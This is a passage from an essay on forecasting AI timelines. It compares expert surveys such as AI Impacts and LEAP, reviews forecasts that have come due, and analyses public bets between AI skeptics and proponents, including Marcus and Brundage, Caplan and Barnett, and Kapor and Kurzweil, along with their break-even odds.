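Surveys record what researchers expected beforehand, which makes them better evidence than claims of foresight made after the event. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the survey a year later.

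### The surveys from 2016 to 2024

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by tasks and full automation of labor by jobs. Full automation means that, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. It told respondents to consider only feasibility for both.

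The first two surveys went to researchers who had published at the same two machine-learning conferences, and their HLMI dates are almost identical. In 2019, between those two surveys, a different team led by Baobao Zhang surveyed 296 researchers, including some who had answered in 2016. As a group, these repeat respondents had moved their date from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang's team reworded or altered many of the questions, which may also explain part of the change. Still, these researchers did not bring their forecasts forward in response to GPT-2, which came out that year.

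*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 survey. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six venues, and 15% took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI risk would not be much more likely to reply than others. Each person answered a random selection of the questions, and 1,714 answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation.

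The date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving moved much less than the date for a 50% chance. It went from 2029 in the 2022 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey. Researchers in 2022 already thought HLMI could arrive very early.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but was slow to publish the results. In April 2026 the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. By October AI Impacts had posted the results, and Todd used them to check forecasts about mathematics. The more than 1,000 researchers surveyed expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Problem, in about 2054. The 2023 survey had put the date at 2050, so at least on this question, the expected date did not get closer.

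### Why the same researchers give such different dates

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for full automation is 69 years after the one for HLMI, but it should be no later. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation too. AI Impacts assigned the two questions to respondents at random, so the gap can't be due to more cautious people answering the one about full automation.

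Grace and colleagues did not know the cause but suggested several possible ones. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and named a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have imagined employers replacing everyone, although they were told to consider only whether it was feasible.

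The form of the question also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asked half the respondents when an event would reach a given probability, and the other half how likely it was to happen by a given year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median raw answers, some of which appear below.

| Question in 2023 | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until a 50% chance? | 20 years | 70 years |
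| What chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| What chance within 40 years? | 50% | Not asked |
| What chance within 50 years? | Not asked | 10% |

The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years when asked one way, and within 40 years when asked the other. The difference was larger for full automation. Grace and colleagues did not know which form of the question gives better forecasts, so they weighted both equally.

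The method of combining answers also affects the date. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by some year at 1%, 5% and 90%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%, so one confident person can shift the mean a lot. Adamczewski used medians, though with very low confidence that they were better, and combined the two questions about automation. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can thus support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date had received far more publicity than the full automation date.

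A single date also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. On Adamczewski's combined measure, a quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Yet when AI Impacts asked people how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much".

With effects this large, none of the dates reliably predicts when HLMI will arrive. Changes between surveys are more informative, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical and a constant bias would affect both years. Even the form of the question that produces later forecasts put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022.

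### A panel of the same people

AI Impacts mostly surveys different people each time. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), a nonprofit that studies prediction, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to ask the same people a new set of questions roughly every month for three years. The panel began with 339 experts. For comparison, the institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

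LEAP counts a wider range of people as experts than AI Impacts does, so its results can't simply be treated as a continuation of the earlier series. Of the 277 experts who responded in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 worked on policy at think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth set of questions, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. In it, 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast they had made about nine months earlier, rating AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale running up to 10. On that scale, credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is at 8 (of the century) and agriculture is at 9 (of the millennium). The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the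 superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. These changes were small given that, over the same period, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured rose from about two hours to at least 16.

The panel also forecast AGI, which LEAP defined as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

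- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it beats a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

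News reports could easily turn this into "experts expect AGI by 2050", but 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Combining the median answers gives a rough overall chance:

chance by a given year = chance before 2100 × chance by that year if it happens

Multiplying gives a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and a 60% chance (0.8 × 0.75) by 2065, so the even-odds date falls between them, probably in the late 2050s. This is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047, even though HLMI also includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. The difference could come from the choice of experts, the wording of the questions, or the requirement that a majority of the panel agree.

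An earlier LEAP question caused a similar confusion. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would later pick slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events, but the institute at first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Someone who was sure that 70% of panelists would choose slow progress and 30% rapid would have answered 30% for rapid, while giving it almost no chance of being the most common choice. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses the mistake, and the institute corrected its report.

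In the April survey, the panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

The longer-range answers imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December would mean a doubling about every seven months, METR's long-run pace. But the median expert gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, which would mean a doubling only every two and a half to three years or so after December 2026. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would grow from the Mythos figure to eight hours in less than ten months. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, or they may have been reluctant to extend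 an exponential trend more than a few months ahead.

LEAP has since turned to other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits.

### Forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts have already met their deadlines, or the outcome has arrived early.

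| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: score on MATH by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| The same forecasters: score on recognizing deliberately distorted images | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Experts, 2022: AI wins Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI Impacts' respondents, 2023: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | 2050 | September 2026 |
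| Todd, August 2025: score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026: longest 50% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November |

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned predictions of AI benchmark scores. The best model at the time scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the forecasters expected slow improvement. They underestimated progress on MATH and also on MMLU, where they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. But they overestimated progress in recognizing images altered to fool the model.

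In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters predicted AI progress and threats to humanity, and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. *Expert Opinion*, an online summary of AI forecasts, reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025.

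A common way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)^2

A forecast's score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since an event with an 8.6% chance should happen about once in twelve tries. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but most of them result from progress in mathematics, so they are not independent.

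LEAP's experts made more accurate forecasts about the hardest mathematics. In August and September 2025, the most confident quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The least confident quarter said 30% or less. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution a year later. Todd, a member of the panel, had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Todd wrote that the mistake was to expect a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

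Todd's review of the past 18 months concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most and that experts had done somewhat better. The review also covered measures besides test scores. Most panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

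In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025, mostly from people early in their careers in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecast was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their success on a one-year forecast is modest support for that date, because extending a trend for a year is much easier than knowing whether it will end in HLMI.

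Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months often took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment.

Forecasters most clearly underestimated AI in mathematics and programming. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77). We therefore have good reason to distrust forecasts that work with checkable answers will be automated late. This doesn't mean HLMI will also come decades early, because it requires even the tasks that prove hardest to automate,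 some of them physical. Respondents in 2023 thought it would be 17 years before a machine could install the wiring in a new house, and these scores don't show that they were wrong.

### Surprise, samples or fashion?

The forecast date for HLMI changed by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and may have surprised researchers, but the change could also have come from asking different people or from a change of mood.

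Changes in who was surveyed explain little of the change in forecasts. Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues had no notable effect on opinion. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the rest, but a rise of ten percentage points in their share of respondents would have moved the average by only about a year. Wording is also unlikely to be the cause, since the questions barely changed.

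It is harder to rule out that researchers were following fashion. The expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but when AI Impacts repeated its questions about 32 specific tasks, those dates moved only one year earlier on average. Researchers expected 21 of the tasks sooner and 11 later. Near-term dates had less room to move, so this is compatible with a real reassessment. It would also fit if researchers had constantly heard that year that human-level AI was close, and had adjusted their answer to the broadest question without thinking much about the details.

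LEAP offers slightly better evidence that forecasters were surprised, because the same people answered twice. According to Todd, superforecasters had underestimated progress more than experts had, and between the two surveys they raised their forecasts by about twice as much as experts did. People who learn from their errors should revise this way. But the panel's public members, whose forecasts had also been too low, barely changed them, and even the superforecasters' revision was small.

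Experts can appear to expect AGI sooner than before because a newer survey reached a different kind of expert. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, where the study was done. In the survey, 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models, but they also chose to work there and many own its shares. A survey that reached more people like them would report earlier dates even if nobody had changed their mind.

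### Doubts about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The AAAI result is compatible with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 because the questions were different. AI Impacts asked when HLMI would arrive, without specifying a method. Someone who thinks larger versions of today's systems will never be enough can still expect new ideas to arrive within two decades. The AAAI result is evidence that many researchers reject the generality claim, which is about continued gains of the present kind, but it is much weaker evidence of when they expect AGI.

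We also don't know which approaches the respondents had in mind. The first reasoning models were six months old when AAAI published the results, and some respondents may have taken "current approaches" to mean training larger models on more text. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, which respondents could reasonably have counted as either a current approach or a new one. It is also unclear how many would give the same answer after the mathematics of autumn 2026.

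## Bets between skeptics and proponents

Survey respondents lose nothing by being wrong, and readers rarely learn what any one of them predicted. A public bet names the forecasters, fixes a deadline and a test, and makes a mistake cost something. The odds also show how confident a bettor should be. Someone who risks an amount *L* to win an amount *W* can expect to profit only if the chance of winning is above

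break-even probability = *L* / (*L* + *W*)

Someone who bets at even stakes should be more than 50% sure of winning, and someone who risks $3 to win $1 should be more than 75% sure. People also bet for publicity or to make a point, so the odds they accept are only a rough guide to what they believe.

### Two skeptics who changed sides

In April 2022 a writer on the forum LessWrong put the chance above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AI timelines*, called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven milestones:

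- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU
- a score above 90% on MATH, without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run that used more than 10^30 FLOP or $1 billion worth of hardware
- a robot that washes dishes and puts them away, reliably and at close to human speed
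- Tesla self-driving software that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

The pair would win an even-stakes bet if no more than one of these happened by January 2026. For a January 2030 deadline, they wanted better odds, risking $1,000 to win $3,000.

Two readers took the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, before he had formally lost, and Besiroglu conceded that December. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a page where people traded on the outcome, Barnett said he expected to lose because he had thought advanced AI was further away than it was and had chosen the milestones carelessly. Anyone who had extended the existing trends would have seen that he would lose unless progress slowed a lot. By 2025 AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but not the dishwashing or driving ones. The result therefore supports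 the continuation claim for tests but not the transfer claim.

Readers objected that the offer did not really challenge the post. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 30% can sensibly refuse a bet that is worth taking only if a related event is more than 50% or 75% likely. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of dangerous AI, so anyone who took that danger seriously should think the milestones much more likely. Another reader pointed out that the 2030 version would tie up money for almost eight years to gain a third, or about 4% a year, which is less than shares usually earn. Money is also worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky got around this problem in their bet on the end of the world by having Caplan pay first. Yudkowsky pays him back with winnings if the world still exists in 2030.

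By January 2023 Barnett was betting on the other side, against Caplan. ChatGPT had just earned a D on Caplan's labor economics exam, and Caplan estimated in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promise. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI of Barnett's choice. Barnett wins $500 if the AI earns an A on at least five of them and loses $500 otherwise. Caplan grades the answers, but if Barnett thinks an exam or its grading is unfair, the economist Alex Tabarrok can replace the exam.

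OpenAI released GPT-4 about two months later. It scored 73 out of 100 on the same labor exam, and 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He refused to concede because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. Barnett had graded GPT-4's answers separately in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, and had also given it an A, though not by a wide margin.

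Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had learned the answers from his blog. A new exam removed that worry, and in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* he gave the model 74 out of 90, well above the 50 needed for an A. The bet runs until 2029, but within three months of making it, Caplan had turned out to be wrong about the speed of progress. One of his readers immediately raised the separate question of whether a model that passes economics exams can do an economist's job.

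Besiroglu also changed sides. In March 2025 Besiroglu, who has since cofounded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, bet against Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. According to *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, AI can write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without detailed guidance and for at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt gave 3-to-1 odds, so he should have been at least 75% sure that AI would fail.

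Litt is also the judge, which makes it hard for other skeptics to call a verdict against him too lenient. He may not need to give a verdict, since he wrote in a statement in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) that he now expected to lose. In a July 2025 passage quoted by Willison (2025), Litt had said that an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis 16 months later.

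### Five pictures

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted that image generators would learn to follow complicated instructions after "a few months of future research". A commenter named Vitor thought this would take something close to general intelligence. They bet $100 on five prompts, including one for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. Under the terms, the best model available on June 1, 2025 would draw ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was right in every detail.

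In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander went back over the attempts.

| Date | Model | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Alexander counted 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3, by Alexander's count |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Even a bet this simple led to an argument about who had won. Alexander declared victory in September 2022, and readers protested. Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labeling company, had his staff check the pictures, and they rejected two of the three Alexander had counted as successes. In one, the llama did not clearly have a bell on its tail. In another, the farmer did not look much like a farmer and the red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander agreed to wait. In 2025 Gwern, the pseudonymous writer who had agreed to settle disputes, ruled that Alexander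 had won.

Forecasters had expected this sooner. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), users of the forecasting site gave a 90% chance that Chen would declare a win in 2023, but he did not. Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast was far too optimistic, since his "few months" turned out to be two and a half years even by his count.

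In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but called the bet stupid. He argued that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and that developers can patch any failure they know about. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander reported a similar failure with a long prompt of his own.

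Memorizing the prompts can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o also correctly drew a new one from Marcus, in which a scientist at a nightclub balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. Marcus called the model markedly better than DALL-E 2 and predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Image generators had become much better at combining objects, as Alexander had bet, but they had not mastered it.

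### The Olympiad odds

In early 2022 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI risk, recorded odds without staking any money. Christiano put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They measured the result in bits of credit:

credit = log2(winner's probability for what happened / loser's probability for it)

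A gold medal would give Yudkowsky log2(16/8), or 1 bit, so an observer who had trusted the two equally would then give his views twice the weight of Christiano's. No medal would give Christiano log2(92/84), or about 0.13 bits, so his views would get about 1.1 times the weight of Yudkowsky's. Christiano later warned that a doubling was probably too much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

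Google and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems. Unlike most forecasters, Christiano had written beforehand how much such a result might change his mind. He said it might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, though by less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems.

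The IMO gold medal was less informative than expected. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. With a different set of problems, the same systems could have missed gold or shown much more ability. Christiano had given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and both systems failed on the sixth.

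### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The best-known open bet between a skeptic and a proponent dates from December 30, 2024, and is between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they set ten tasks, leaving out physical work such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

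A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide and will have wide discretion. Under the terms, a task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to a task, but ten separate systems would not count.

The judges do not have to rule until after the deadline. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, reviewed the list at the end of 2025 and thought AI could perhaps do the reading task, but not any four of the ten. By that assessment, Marcus had correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four by then. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which AI plays a complex board game repeatedly, and the first results suggested that models have trouble learning from experience. The right-hand column below is an estimate based on this kind of evidence about particular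 tasks, and there is little evidence for the writing tasks.

| Task | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Open: benchmark scores do not settle it |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the New York Times, without invented facts | Open: the writing may be good enough, but inventions would disqualify it |
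| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Doubtful, given Epoch AI's board game results |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open: invented cases are easy to catch, but persuasiveness is a matter of opinion |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Close, but "reliably" and "bug-free" are strict conditions |
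| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction, almost unaided | Doubtful, and a matter of taste |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays almost unaided | Doubtful, and a matter of taste |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries almost unaided | Disputed |
| 10. Translate arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

On the ninth task, Brundage could point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which Kahn reported in September in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges* (2026). Marcus could answer that one theorem is not a new paradigm and that mathematicians dispute how much of the method was OpenAI's own.

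The tenth task has seen the clearest progress. Proofs written for people skip obvious steps, but the proof-checking language Lean requires every step. Mathematicians expected a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Anthropic finished one in September 2026, after dozens of AI agents had worked for 11 days under one researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages across some 500 articles. Dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff took 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

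Both proofs are far larger than anything the bet requires. In a footnote, Marcus and Brundage limited the task to proofs that rely only on results already in formal libraries or need limited extra reading. But the footnote also requires 20 successes out of 20, on papers from different areas of mathematics, whereas Anthropic and Axiom each chose their own target and could keep working until the proof passed. Lean's public leaderboard for hard translation problems provides broader evidence. Axiom's system had solved 264 of these problems by September 2026. A perfect score on 20 ordinary papers now looks well within reach, although nobody has to run the test before the bet ends.

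Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. AI may fail only two of the ten tasks. If the outcomes were independent, it would need about an 89% chance of success on each task for him to break even. With an 80% chance on each, he would win only 68% of the time. Three of the tasks involve books, screenplays and discoveries, and few people could do any of them. Even if AI did the other seven perfectly, including writing flawless software, mastering new games and translating any proof, Brundage would lose if it failed all three. Losing would show that he was overconfident about 2027, but not that Marcus is right about the limits of neural networks.

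The 91% may also overstate how sure Brundage was. Both men promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. If Brundage thought a dollar to Marcus's charity did half as much good as a dollar to his own, losing would cost him the equivalent of $10,000, and he would break even at 83%. The odds are even weaker evidence of what Marcus believed, and he added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from them. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

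### Conversation and economic growth

The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a much older bet on general intelligence. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with a computer and with people. Turing held that the computer has reached human-level intelligence if the judges cannot reliably tell which is which. He left out most of the practical details, and *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) supplies them. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must match or beat that of at least two of the people.

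The length of the interviews matters because short conversations are easier to fake. In 2014 the organizers of another contest announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil had good reason to welcome the news, but he found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript to show why, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected many dubious claims before a real success. In 2025 users of Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave a computer an 85% chance of meeting the wager's terms in time. A pass would show that AI can imitate a person in conversation for two hours. That would be good evidence for the generality claim but not proof, because the interviews cannot test physical skills or months of work on one project.

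The largest of these bets is about the economy and tests the transfer claim. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, US economic output per person would grow by at least 15% within a year. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not. Output per person usually grows by about 2% a year. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. Only growth above the previous peak counts, so a rebound from a recession would not qualify. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide output by the number of humans.

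These odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth. The bet is worthwhile for MacAskill's side if they think the chance is even a little higher than that, so all three members could accept it while expecting to lose. A win for Moll and Ho would be weak evidence against the transfer claim, because MacAskill would have to pay even if AI tripled the ordinary growth rate, which would be the biggest economic change in generations.

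### Which claims the bets test

| Bet | Stakes | Proponent breaks even at | Main claim tested | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002 | $20,000 in all | 50%, at equal stakes | Generality | Open until the end of 2029 |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2022 | None | No money at stake | Continuation | AI reached gold in 2025 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, 2022 | Up to $1,000 | 50% for 2026, 75% for 2030 | Continuation | Skeptics conceded in 2023 |
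| Vitor and Alexander, 2022 | $100 each | 50% | Continuation | Proponent won in 2025 |
| Caplan and Barnett, 2023 | $500 each | 50% | Continuation | Open until January 2029 |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | $2,000 against $20,000 | 91% | Generality | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Litt and Besiroglu, 2025 | 3 to 1 | 25% | Continuation | Open until March 2030; skeptic expects to lose |
| Moll and Ho against MacAskill and others, 2026 | $240,000 against $60,000 | 20% | Transfer | Open until the end of 2033 |

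Skeptics have lost, or have said they will probably lose, every bet about exams, benchmarks or prompts. Forecasters in the surveys also underestimated progress on such tasks. The bets on general intelligence and the economy are all still open, so skeptics of the generality and transfer claims have not yet lost money on them.

Most of the stakes are small. Losing $100 or $500 hardly hurts a well-known writer, and the public embarrassment probably matters more. Even the growth bet depends on the loser choosing to pay, since nobody has put the money in escrow.

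### Proponents' misses and the bets nobody made

Proponents have often been wrong in public, but usually without money at stake. Taylor checked predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI:

- Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of the year.
- Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September.
- One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Problem that year.
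- The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.

Some of these people had the direction right but expected progress too soon. AI solved a Millennium Problem about nine months after the deadline, and by 2026 Claude models were writing 80% of Anthropic's new code. Predictions about whole occupations have missed by much more. As of September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled predictions, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The four that failed included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by about 2021.

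These counts exaggerate how often proponents are wrong, because the Ledger records the loudest predictions, and Taylor noted that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI. Bets are selective in a different way. Both sides must accept the same terms, and the people with the most extreme views may never agree to any. In 2022 Marcus challenged Musk to bet on AGI, using five tasks that included the code and proof tasks now in the bet with Brundage. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) reported that other experts had joined and raised the pool to $500,000, but that Musk had not replied. His silence doesn't show that he doubted his forecast, because winning $500,000 would have meant little to him, while losing would have embarrassed him in public.

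## Four views of where the trends lead

People who accept the same measurements of past progress disagree about what comes next, and most hold one of four views. The AI Futures Project and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect AI to take over AI research within a few years and speed it up enormously. Ege Erdil and Toby Ord expect progress to continue but think full automation is probably more than a decade away. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread slowly, however capable it becomes. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think current methods lack something that general intelligence needs.

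### AI takes over AI research

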